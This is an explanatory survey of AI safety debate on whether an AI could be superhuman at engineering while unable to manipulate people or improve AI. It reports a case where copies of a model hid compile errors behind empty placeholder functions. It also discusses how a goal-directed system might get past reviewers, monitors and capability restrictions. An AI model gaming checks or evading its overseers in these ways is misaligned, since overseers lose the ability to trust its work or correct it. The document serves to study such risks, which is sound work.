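# Whether an AI can be superhuman at engineering yet deliberately weak at manipulation and self-improvement

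## What the question asks

AI safety is the study of how people can build and use artificial intelligence without losing control of it. One hope in the field is to build an AI that designs machines, materials and software better than any human but is deliberately kept poor at manipulating people and at improving AI systems, including itself. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, and they hold four positions: that superhuman engineering brings the other two abilities with it, that a general AI could do the engineering without modelling minds, that specialised systems with limited knowledge could do it, and that restrictions should apply to how AI is used rather than to its abilities.

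Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out a series of human orders, each small enough to finish with a bounded amount of effort. One variety, the "behaviorist genie", would understand the material world well enough, perhaps, to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds barely or not at all. Another, the "known-algorithm AI", would modify itself weakly or never, so its makers would still mostly know how it worked. The AI in question here would have both limits. According to the entry, confining an AI to tasks might turn the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" into "insanely difficult".

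K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, gives a more practical picture in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). He says an AI engineering system should discuss requirements with its users, generate candidate designs, test them in simulation, evaluate the results, present and explain the designs, repeat the process where necessary, and remember what it has discovered. Most of these tasks involve physics and record-keeping, but discussing requirements and explaining designs require conversations with people, which is one reason weakness at manipulation is harder to specify than it first appears.

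The question singles out manipulation and self-improvement because either could undermine people's control of an AI. People keep control by inspecting what the system proposes and then approving, correcting or stopping it. A system skilled at manipulation could influence the people who do the inspecting, for instance by convincing a reviewer that an alarming test result does not matter. Self-improvement could make the inspection out of date. Testers need weeks or months to decide how far to trust a system, and the system or its successors could gain ability faster than that. The hope is only that an AI weak in both areas would leave people able to say no to it. These weaknesses would not address the dangers of superhuman engineering itself, which include weapons.

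### Bostrom's superpowers and stunting

The idea of treating these abilities separately goes back at least to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace, who ran a weekly reading group on the book, summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Technology research would yield military force, surveillance and space transport, social manipulation would help the AI escape human control and win support, and intelligence amplification would let it bootstrap its intelligence.

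Bostrom thought that AIs might have very different skill profiles, so a machine strong in technology research but weak in manipulation and self-improvement is conceivable. But he also thought a profile might change. An AI with strong research skills might build itself the social skills it lacked, and in his takeover scenario the system perhaps acquires all the missing superpowers while improving itself. A system that can improve itself could therefore fix its own weakness at manipulation, whereas a skilled manipulator that cannot improve AI would need to get people to do that work for it.

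Bostrom also discussed deliberately limiting an AI's faculties, which he called "stunting". It is one of the "capability control" methods, which limit what an AI can do, as opposed to "motivation selection", which shapes what it tries to do. According to John Danaher's account of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thought developers would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be impossible to constrain. Grace's summary of the stunting passage, in *Superintelligence 13*, lists two difficulties. Developers may struggle to limit a system enough to make it safe while leaving it useful. If they try to do so by limiting its information, a strong AI may still infer a great deal from very little.

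The reading group's discussion quickly raised the problem of weakening some of an AI's abilities without weakening others. Somebody asked whether it helps or hurts that an AI will probably have many abilities, each at its own level. One participant thought that being able to adjust many abilities separately would make the right combination easier to find. Another argued, from the effects of drugs on the brain, that it is harder to change only one part of a mind that has many modules. A third listed subjects to keep from a stunted AI, including chip design, programming languages and "nano engineering", and expected the result to be an excellent service robot. Such an AI would be a hopeless engineer, however, and the question is whether an AI can be limited much more selectively.

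### The three abilities

Engineering ability is skill at designing artefacts, including software, that meet a specification given by someone else. It does not include deciding what should be built, such as whether a city needs a bridge.

Manipulation is changing what people believe or do by means that bypass or exploit their judgement, such as false urgency, flattery or a misleading selection of facts. Persuasion is the wider class and includes honest argument. An engineer who uses correct figures to show a client that a cheaper alloy will crack has persuaded the client without manipulating them. But honest argument and manipulation draw on some of the same knowledge. A system's human model is whatever lets it predict what people believe, want or will do, and a good one helps the system both to explain a design clearly and to talk a client into a bad design.

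Self-improvement is the loosest of the three terms, because it covers any way in which an AI system makes AI more capable. A system might change itself by rewriting its own code or adjusting its internal settings. It might design and train a successor that replaces it. Or it might speed up human AI research by writing the software for experiments or designing the hardware they run on, in which case the system itself need not change. A developer who stops a system from changing its own code has therefore not stopped it from designing a better system or making human researchers more productive.

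### Inability, refusal and blocked access

A system may fail to do something harmful because of inability, refusal or blocked access. Inability means it cannot do the thing even when it or its user tries. A program that only predicts airflow over a wing cannot write a deceptive letter, however its user prompts it. Refusal means the system can do the thing but declines, as when a chatbot that writes fluent letters turns down a request for a fraudulent one. Blocked access means it has the skill but lacks the means, as when a system has the expertise to train a successor but no computers to train it on.

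In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinctions with the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal. Bostrom's methods also roughly fit this scheme. Stunting is meant to produce inability, "boxing" (limiting an AI's contact with the outside world) to block access, and motivation selection to produce something like refusal.

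Of these safeguards, refusal fails if someone tricks or retrains the system, and blocked access fails if someone restores it. Inability holds whatever the system's goals are and whoever is using it, and people who hope for a weak manipulator usually hope for a system that is unable to manipulate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that the first formal arguments for the safety of leading AI systems will probably rest on evidence of inability, meaning evidence that a system falls short of dangerous thresholds. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects such arguments to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems. A superhuman engineer that could not manipulate would have to be an exception to that forecast.

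### General and specialised systems

The diamond's first protection is weak because infants grow up. Drexler uses infants to make a related point about machines. People consider infants intelligent because of what they can learn, although they lack nearly every adult skill, so he insists on separating superhuman learning ability from superhuman competence. A system with an enormous capacity to learn may not yet know anything about rhetoric or chip design, but it will be incapable in those areas only until it learns about them.

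A general system is a single system that can learn and plan across most subjects. A specialised system, such as a chess program, is trained for one family of tasks and has little ability outside it. Specialised systems are ordinarily weak at manipulation, but it is uncertain whether one could do enough engineering to be worth having. With a general system, the main doubt is whether it can be good at engineering and still be weak at manipulation.

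The best-known general AI systems today are language models, and how developers train them is relevant to nearly every part of the dispute. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the model a huge collection of text in small pieces. At each step the model assigns probabilities to what the next piece will be, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. Over trillions of repetitions the model learns grammar, chemistry and programming, along with a good deal about how people flatter, bargain and argue, because all of these help to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The scorer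 may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers do not install abilities one at a time in either stage, so there is no separate component for manipulation that they could leave out.

### Three design tasks

Engineering problems differ a great deal in how close they come to the two unwanted abilities.

Drexler uses the design of hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound, as an example of a competence that could be narrow and still superhuman. The structural, mechanical, thermal and aerodynamic problems have to be solved jointly, because the airflow heats the skin, the heat weakens and bends the structure, and the bent structure alters the airflow. The work is difficult, but it seems to require neither manipulation nor self-improvement. A simulator can score a candidate design without any reference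 to what people think or want, and improving the design does not make the AI more capable.

Designing a city transit network does require a model of people, though possibly a coarse one. A designer has to estimate how many drivers would switch to a bus that came every eight minutes, how much passengers dislike changing trains, and which districts empty out at what hour. A system that cannot estimate these things will design routes that people don't use. But forecasting the behaviour of a hundred thousand commuters from travel surveys is very different from knowing what would persuade one undecided member of the city council. It is unclear how much of the coarse knowledge a system can have before it becomes able to work out how to persuade particular people.

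The third task is to design a chip for training AI. Like the airframe, it requires technical knowledge but no psychology. The designer needs to know about circuits, heat, memory and the arithmetic of training, which is mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers. Drexler names "computer architects" beside aircraft designers in his examples of narrow specialists. Yet a chip that does this arithmetic faster or more cheaply lets a developer train a more capable model on the same budget. The designer therefore contributes directly to better AI by meeting its specification, even if it cannot alter its own code.

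### How far engineering ability has come

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept occurring in the original. The job took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising and up to 64 copies of the model working at once. Sumner says it cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed a year.

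Sumner did supervise the work. He spent about three hours with the model deciding how patterns in one language should map onto the other, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. Some copies of the model then wrote the new code while others, seeing only the changes, looked for faults in it. The first complete draft failed to compile, with some 16,000 errors. At one stage the copies began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which hid the errors without fixing them. Sumner stopped this by changing their instructions. He merged the new version once it passed the entire test suite on all six platforms, and he reports 19 known regressions since, all now fixed.

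Sumner has a stake in how his account is received, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, partly checked the account by searching his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the new version is in use, but not the cost or the 11 days. The task was also unusually well suited to a machine, because the old program served as a complete specification and more than a million automatic checks showed whether the new one matched it. Anyone designing a hypersonic airframe has no such specification or checks, and has to invent a design, which is harder than translating one.

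Sumner directed the work through Claude Code, which itself runs on Bun. Since June 2026 Claude Code has used the translated version, and it starts about 10 per cent faster on Linux. This hardly counts as self-improvement, because a quicker start does not make a model more capable. But within about five weeks, a routine piece of engineering had become part of the tool that produced it.

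## The case that engineering ability brings the others with it

People who think engineering, manipulation and self-improvement are inseparable argue that AI systems are software, so an AI that improves software in general will sooner or later improve AI. They would therefore expect loops like the one between Bun and Claude Code. They also argue that designing a machine and manipulating a person take the same kind of planning, and that a strong reasoner can work out facts its developers withheld. Even if these arguments are sound, they support different conclusions. Separation might be impossible, possible but short-lived, or achievable only if developers work for it.

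### AI design as a branch of engineering

The statistician I. J. Good made the first argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the modern case took shape, quotes this passage. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he wanted it docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

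Applied to a superhuman engineer, the argument runs:

1. AI systems are artefacts that people design.
2. A system that is better than people at designing artefacts is better than people at designing AI systems.
3. People designed this system. It can therefore design a better AI than they can, and so a better one than itself.

The first premise needs a small qualification, because developers design a network's architecture and training procedure and choose its data, but its abilities come out of training. This weakens the argument only slightly, since a better designer could produce a better model by improving all three.

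The argument depends much more on its second premise, that skill at design extends to every kind of artefact. Good did not need to defend this premise, because he defined his machine as better than people at everything. A system that designs superb airframes but knows nothing about training neural networks does not fit that definition, so his argument does not apply to it. But the AI in question here is meant to design software better than any human, and AI is software. To keep it weak at self-improvement, its makers would have to remove a central part of its expertise.

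Good's definition also makes his machine a superhuman manipulator, since talking people into things is an intellectual activity. But here Good assumes the point in dispute, and nothing in his reasoning shows that skill with machines leads to skill with people.

The third step also has a gap. If designs leave no room for improvement, a designer that is better than people might only reach the same designs faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state all the premises that Good's argument needs. He called them equivalence, extension and amplification. Roughly, they say that machines can match human intelligence, that they can then exceed it, and that the process can continue to intelligence far beyond ours. The extension premise fills the gap. It relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human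 intelligence* explains as a method of making intelligent systems that people can improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Programming probably qualifies, since all known software seems improvable. Copying a human brain cell by cell might not, because making a perfect copy doesn't show how to make a better brain.

In a reply to his critics, Chalmers (2012) restated his conclusion that there will be superintelligent systems within centuries unless "certain specific defeating conditions obtain". A developer who kept a system away from AI design would presumably create such a condition. Chalmers's argument therefore leaves open whether someone could prevent this outcome.

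The singularity hypothesis also claims more than this dispute requires. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique, describes it as the claim that some quantity, such as general intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate until it breaks the continuity of human history. But a system that can design even one better successor already has the ability to self-improve that its makers hoped to leave out, even if the gains shrink with every later generation.

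If Good's argument is sound, a machine superhuman at *all* design must be able to improve AI. Its developers can prevent it from doing so only by blocking its access or training it to refuse. The argument proves nothing about a machine that is superhuman at some kinds of design and ignorant of others.

### Whether a system would try

Good argued that a machine could improve AI but said little about why it would. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) reasoned that a system that improves its own software or hardware will reach its goals more effectively from then on, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to improve itself. For example, an AI transit planner meant to cut journey times would benefit from a faster way of searching through routes, both on its current network and on every network it planned afterwards.

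In a talk the same year, which he published as a transcript titled *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) applied this even to a robot that only plays chess. His argument covers any design, including neural networks and theorem provers, as long as the robot chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He also called attempts to restrict such a system hopeless, comparing them to whacking moles. If developers hide the machine code, he argued, the system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build another agent to do the forbidden computation.

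The strength of Omohundro's argument for self-improvement depends on the system's goal. A chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible, forever, would benefit from a better algorithm in every future game, while a system that designs one airframe in a week and then stops would benefit only during that week. Arbital's task-directed AI is an attempt to use this difference. Omohundro's argument applies much less strongly to it, though a long or difficult task could still make some self-improvement worthwhile.

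There is a further complication, which Omohundro saw himself. A change that subtly altered the system's goals would be a disaster by its present standards, so he expected systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. Peter Salib, a law professor, goes much further. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have. In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the steel collector starts to take apart its creator's hardware. Copying the goal exactly may not help. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the copy is a rival. (Salib says that "fear" can be a metaphor throughout: it is enough that the system acts as if afraid.)

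Salib concludes that much depends on which ability AI gains first: improving AI, recognising the danger in doing so, or making a successor safe for its creator. He thinks a system of roughly human ability would recognise the danger before it could remove it, and he predicts that progress will pause at about that level if the AIs get to decide. They may not, because developers want better AI and can ask a system to work on a successor even if it has no motive of its own to do so. An AI that stays as it is out of caution is also choosing not to improve itself, which does not reassure anyone who wanted it to be unable to.

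If Omohundro is right, the separation is unstable because a goal-directed system will try to get past any limit that hinders its goals. The same tendency could lead it to manipulate people. Omohundro's examples of barriers are all technical, but a reviewer who has to approve each change is also a barrier, and a system can get past a reviewer by influencing what they think.

### Source code and learned numbers

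Omohundro described a machine that studies and rewrites its own code, which fits a conventional program, where the instructions contain the skill, much better than it fits a neural network. The program that runs a large language model is short, and much the same program can run a brilliant model or a useless one. The difference lies in billions of parameters set by training, hardly any of which means anything by itself. Yudkowsky, in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, called them "noninspectable vectors of floating-point numbers", and Salib makes a similar point about machine learning generally. A model with full access to its own parameters would see the same unexplained numbers that its developers see. Perhaps a superhuman engineer would learn to read them, but Good's argument gives no reason to assume so.

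Most of the argument still holds if an AI cannot read its own parameters, because human researchers cannot read them either, yet they have improved AI enormously. They change the network's layout or the training procedure, find better data, build faster chips, train a new model and measure the result. An AI with the relevant engineering skill can do this work too, and most of it requires no access to the AI's own parameters. Denying it that access therefore blocks only the least promising way to build better AI.

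The change does undermine the idea that AI must improve itself to become very capable. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2021, Ngo claimed that Yudkowsky's early writing had concentrated too much on recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed the duller possibility that developers could run ten thousand specialised chips at once and get powerful abilities without any self-improvement by the AI. But he denied ever presenting self-improvement as the way AI would reach human-level generality. He had claimed that it would take a sufficiently capable system much further, and he still expected this of any such system that escaped control. A superhuman engineer could therefore exist without ever having improved an AI. This is some encouragement to people who want to keep engineering and self-improvement apart, but it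 doesn't show that such an engineer would be unable to improve AI.

### The planning argument

Yudkowsky explains directly why an excellent engineer should be good at handling people, which Good and Omohundro do not. In his account, a planner predicts the result of a possible action, scores that result against a goal, and looks for an action that scores higher. If the nose of a hypersonic aircraft overheats, the planner considers a blunter shape, a different alloy or a coolant channel, predicts the temperature for each, and keeps whatever works. If a safety board then refuses to approve the design, the planner can use the same search to win approval, predicting how the board would react to a new test, a new argument or a private conversation with the chairman. Yudkowsky's list of the difficulties of AI safety, published by MIRI, includes among the dangerous systems one that is clever enough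 to "treat humans as manipulable machinery".

Yudkowsky defended this view against Ngo in written conversations that MIRI organised from September 2021. In the first, they discussed whether an AI could be far better than people at science but lack the means or inclination to take over the world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars superbly but cannot drive blue ones. He argued that training finds whatever patterns work for red cars, and that those patterns also work for blue cars "whether you like it or not". As evidence, he pointed out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Their brains evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people, yet can also design cars and prove theorems. He also cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which generalised across subjects more than the economist Robin Hanson had thought likely in an earlier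 debate with Yudkowsky.

The car analogy makes the conclusion look easier than it is, because paint makes no difference to driving, while a hot wing and a hesitant councillor behave very differently. A planner can use the same search on the wing and the councillor only if it can predict how each will behave. If it searches superbly but models people poorly, its plans for dealing with people will be poor. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to show that an AI that searches well will model people well.

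Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed scientific reasoning using the example of nanotechnology, meaning machinery built to atomic precision. Yudkowsky thought that a system inventing it would have to throw away old assumptions, find new ways of representing its questions, decide which questions to ask and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in fields where real tests are expensive and nobody can simulate a billion examples for training. If a system is that powerful, he asked, "why is it not also noticing that the world contains humans?" He also asked why it would not notice itself.

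Ngo had several doubts. One concerned the way people reason about abilities they do not understand. Yudkowsky had warned him that ignorance makes abilities look more separate than they are. Ngo answered that there is also a bias the other way:

> as long as we don't know the mechanisms […] we'll tend to lump them together

Yudkowsky accepted this. He said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

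Ngo's other doubts were about training. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete with each other and hardly at all to do science, so he thought a machine trained for science could have a very different balance of abilities. He also thought a system would have difficulty learning that it was an AI in training if nothing in its training rewarded that knowledge. An agent that had only run experiments lasting hours or days might reason very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because it had never needed a long memory. Yudkowsky replied that skills extend beyond the conditions they were trained in. His example was Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) that could then handle about 4,000. Ngo did not find a tenfold increase surprising. He claimed only that a system can have a little of the ability to plan effects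 on the world without having a lot of it. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery, since whoever can make one mRNA vaccine can nearly make a million.

Ngo suggested that engineers could build early engines without much grasp of the deep principles, but Yudkowsky objected that steam engines had needed a quantitative understanding of heat and its flow. Ngo said that walking through the invention of nanotechnology made Yudkowsky's position more compelling, though he could not tell how much of this came from a vague sense that intelligence is magic. He still expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems.

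Yudkowsky also conceded more than his reputation suggests. He thought it plausible that somebody could build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not an agent with goals in the world. He ranked "engineering nanosystems" as lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in great detail, which are close to self-improvement and manipulation. He guessed that the first workable safety method would consist almost entirely of getting an AI not to think about dangerous topics that its task did not require. He repeatedly said that he was describing what would happen first with methods like today's, not what was possible in principle. He makes the same reservation in his list for MIRI, where he says he thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

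So the planning argument, even as Yudkowsky, its best-known defender, states it, shows only that separation does not happen by default. It also concerns extremely powerful systems. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI could perform a "pivotal act", an act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In a later debate with Shah about AI that would do safety research, he compared asking for a safely weak system that does world-saving work to asking for "nonwet water". But he expected narrow systems to make their owners billions of dollars in the meantime. Someone who would be content with a better aircraft or bus network can accept much of what he says and still hope for a superhuman engineer with a poor model of humans.

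How feasible such a machine is depends partly on how planning ability develops. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require the dangerous kind of reasoning. But he expected AI to develop it gradually, as its rules of thumb became less shallow, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break between shallow rules and real planning. If Shah is right, there may be a long period in which AI is already very useful for engineering but still clumsy at planning around people. Yudkowsky could imagine an AI scientist that worked by having ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though it would have surprised him. The translation of Bun was perhaps a little like this. Even Drexler, who favours specialised systems, admits that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum.

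Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, have since put the general claim more mildly. In *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an entry in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer that it does, but with "substantial overlap". They expect AI to surpass people at an ever wider range of skills, including some of immense practical importance. This forecast about where AI development is heading is compatible with one developer building a lopsided machine on purpose. Researchers can measure how far abilities overlap in existing systems.

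### Working out what the makers withheld

A developer who accepts this argument might still try to keep an AI's model of humans poor by limiting what the AI learns. One reader of the first conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky proposed hiding enough about physics and human biology that an AI could not model the world well enough to take it over, but could still produce useful answers.

Yudkowsky had attacked this idea years earlier in a short story, "That Alien Message" (2008). In the story, humanity lives inside a simulation, and slow-witted beings outside send it a few images, years apart. Brilliant scientists study each image for as long as they need, work out the physics of the outside world, and defeat the senders before the senders understand what is happening. Yudkowsky meant the scientists to represent a superintelligent AI and the senders to represent its makers. He added that an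 ideal reasoner watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

The reasoning behind the story is partly mathematical. One bit of information answers a yes-or-no question, and at best it eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. With *n* bits, a perfect reasoner could at best narrow 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities down to one. Thirty bits could pick out one possibility from about a billion, and an ordinary photograph takes up millions of bits. People extract only a tiny part of what such evidence could tell them, so a much better reasoner could learn far more from it.

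This is an upper limit, however, and the evidence may provide far less information. A reasoner learns nothing from bits it could already predict, and bits about one subject may be irrelevant to another. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, no amount of intelligence can choose between them from that data. Three webcam frames of the falling apple can make general relativity a candidate, but they cannot show that it is true. From the seats, controls and acceleration limits in the specification of a hypersonic airframe, a reasoner might infer how large the pilots are and how much strain their bodies can take, but it would learn almost nothing about whether the chief engineer responds to flattery.

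A system might also acquire a skill by practice, without any human record of it. Yudkowsky's list gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But the rules of Go are a perfect simulator of the game. Nothing comparable exists for people, so a system would have to practise manipulation on real people or on a human model good enough to stand in for them, which is what its developers meant to withhold.

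If the inference argument is sound, an AI kept ignorant of a subject can't be relied on to stay ignorant, and how much it learns depends on the information it gets through its work. The designer of a training chip may see little beyond circuits and workloads. A transit planner sees travel surveys from the start and later the council's objections to each draft. The kind of engineering system Drexler describes talks with its users and remembers what it learns, so it collects evidence about particular people in every meeting, including which explanations they accepted.

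## The case for a general AI that does not model minds

A developer who cannot keep evidence about people away from an AI might still limit how the AI uses it. Supporters of the second position accept that a general system will model people whenever that helps it, so they want to build in a restriction that prevents this. The system could reason about alloys, proteins and traffic as deeply as its developers liked, but it could reason about minds only in a few crude ways they had approved.

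### The behaviorist genie

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a general AI that would model minds only with methods on an approved list. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out orders, and "behaviorist" alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. An AI transit planner of this kind might have a table of how many passengers a route loses for each extra minute of waiting, but it could not work out what a particular councillor fears.

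Arbital connects detailed models of minds with four dangers. The AI might manipulate its programmers or recursively improve itself. It might reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, which could then influence it. It might also simulate a person in so much detail that the simulation was conscious and could suffer, which Bostrom calls "mind crime". Preventing the AI from modeling minds in detail would reduce all four dangers and leave its understanding of matter intact. Arbital therefore counts the genie among the "fairly few open candidates" for a limit that makes AI safer without making it useless.

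The restriction should also hinder self-improvement, though the reason is less obvious. It covers AI minds as well as human ones, including the genie's own. A system that rewrites its own reasoning has to predict how it will think afterwards, much as an engineer who reshapes a wing has to predict the new airflow. If it can't model its own thinking in any detail, it can't easily tell an improvement from a mistake. It would have the same problem designing a successor's reasoning.

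Arbital claims only that the restriction would make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible", and even this may overstate the effect on some kinds of self-improvement. A genie could still improve AI by trial and measurement, as human researchers do, or by designing better training chips. The restriction would mainly hinder an AI that tried to improve its reasoning by understanding how that reasoning works.

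### Two ways to build one

In one of Arbital's designs, the genie is allowed to change itself, but it monitors its own modelling. When a problem starts to involve minds, the genie switches to an approved class of simple models. It would have to detect every such case, including attempts to model things that people only partly affect. A genie designing airframes would meet few of these cases, but one planning transit would meet them constantly, because people affect traffic, fares and the date a tunnel opens.

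The simple models would also have to be too crude to be conscious, so the makers would need a test to certify that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover, without loopholes, every hypothesis the AI might consider and every program it might write or become, and still approve enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. The AI might be allowed a better model of what its programmers intend, though not one good enough to manipulate them. Because this AI can change itself, its goals would have to include keeping all these restrictions.

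In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains that it is hard to cut one subject out of an AI's picture of the world because most facts are connected to many others. If an AI predicts everything except the contents of your basement, it will probably develop something that works like a model of your basement without technically being one, because this improves its other predictions. He also imagines a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid noticing that the digits add up to nine, which shows that 333 is divisible by nine, and could not safely multiply 3 by 111.

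A transit planner could get around a ban on modelling councillors in the same way. Suppose it learns to estimate an "expected delay" for every proposed route, based on whose district the route crosses and how the planner words the proposal. The planner would then have a model of the council, though nothing in it would be labelled as one. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build an exclusion that a self-modifying AI would keep, but he added that a practical exclusion need not be perfect. A planner that predicts the council only slightly better than chance would have little ability to manipulate it.

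The other design avoids some of this difficulty by giving up self-modification. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that its makers build from algorithms they understand. Its power might come from a very large cluster of computers, and people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. If the AI needs their approval for each new subject, they can refuse to let it model distant superintelligences or plan ways to manipulate programmers.

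This takes a great deal of vigilance. Arbital gives the example of an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling every second, while a person has to check each one. It is also not enough to intend that the AI won't improve itself. People cannot rewrite their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. An AI that thinks very differently from how it would like to think might build similar tools for itself, and some of these attempts could get past its monitors.

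A commenter on the entry saw no meaningful difference between an AI modifying itself and an AI doing ordinary AI design, which already relies on powerful software. The reply was that people should worry about changes that leave them unable to understand the system, and that ordinary neural network training need not do this. The reply also cited Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat, which improved itself somewhat but left all the problems of control to Lenat.

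Today's language models only partly fit this design, because people can't approve or reject each subject a model thinks about unless they can see which subjects those are.

### Why a reviewer might prefer an ignorant designer

The genie's supporters want it to be unable to manipulate people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) give another reason to keep an AI ignorant of people, which applies even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

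"Thoughts on Human Models" gives the example of an AI used to design a new city's mass transit system. Its makers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They first run it in isolation on data about an invented city, and then on data about stranger ones. Each time it produces sensible-looking designs, with measurements and arguments in their favour. The makers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

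Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the AI models people. Designing a bad transit network that looks good may be easier than designing a good one. An AI that knows what its reviewers approve of can aim for their approval, and they won't notice when a design they approve of is bad. An AI that knows about transit but nothing about reviewers has no particular way to make a bad design look good, so its good-looking designs are more likely to be good.

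Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all designs are good and that reviewers approve nine in ten of the good ones. If they also approve one in ten of the bad ones, 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the planner has learned what reviewers like and gets six in ten of the bad designs past them, that share falls to 60 per cent. Approval is then much weaker evidence that a design is good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

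Kumar and Garrabrant call this the loss of an independent audit, and compare it to an exam. If a student studies the subject and then takes the exam, the mark is good evidence of what they know. If the student studies past papers instead, the mark increasingly measures skill at passing exams. Removing human models does not completely remove the problem, because engineers who reject a flawed design will change the system and run it again, and after enough rounds they may keep a version that happens to fool them. But this selection happens only between versions, whereas an AI that models its reviewers can aim for their approval throughout its work.

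The argument is strongest where human judgement is the only test available. The result of a wind tunnel test does not depend on what the airframe's designer knows about its reviewers. Simulated journey times can reveal some faults in a transit network, but others appear only after people have lived with it.

### From modelling people to manipulating them

Kumar and Garrabrant extend the argument from designs to anything an AI might do that people would object to, such as breaking into secure systems, hiding its activity or manipulating its makers. An AI can do these things more easily if it can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in building a system that understands people could produce one that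 uses its understanding against them.

They therefore consider ordinary programming mistakes. A mistake may produce a system slightly different from the one designed, so developers should want every system close to the intended one to be safe as well. If a mistake leaves an AI pursuing some goal without limit, it would be better for that goal to be puzzle-solving than something about human preferences, especially if the mistake has also reversed the goal's sign, so that the AI seeks what it should avoid.

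OpenAI had an accident of this kind while training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. The instructions told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but a bug reversed the reward, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep until the training had finished. The language stayed natural because of a second effect of the same bug. Training had used information about what people disliked to steer the model towards it.

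This supports the claim that errors are worse when they involve human preferences, but it does not show that a system that models people is close to being a skilled manipulator. GPT-2 produced text that people would hate, which is far easier than talking them into something.

### What the restriction would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that human models are hard to avoid, because knowledge of people helps an AI be useful. If an AI lacks that knowledge, somebody has to turn each worthwhile task into a precise problem that does not mention people. Even if the AI has mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, people have to work out without its help how to use it to make the world better.

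Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit network is for passengers, so it is hard even to state the problem without modelling people. Abstract puzzles also contain a little information about their makers, particularly if the puzzles stand in for practical human problems.

A written specification usually leaves out something that matters. A planner told to minimise average journey time might abandon a remote suburb because nobody thought to forbid it. An AI could avoid this by working out what its users meant, but Kumar and Garrabrant know of no way to do that without modelling the users.

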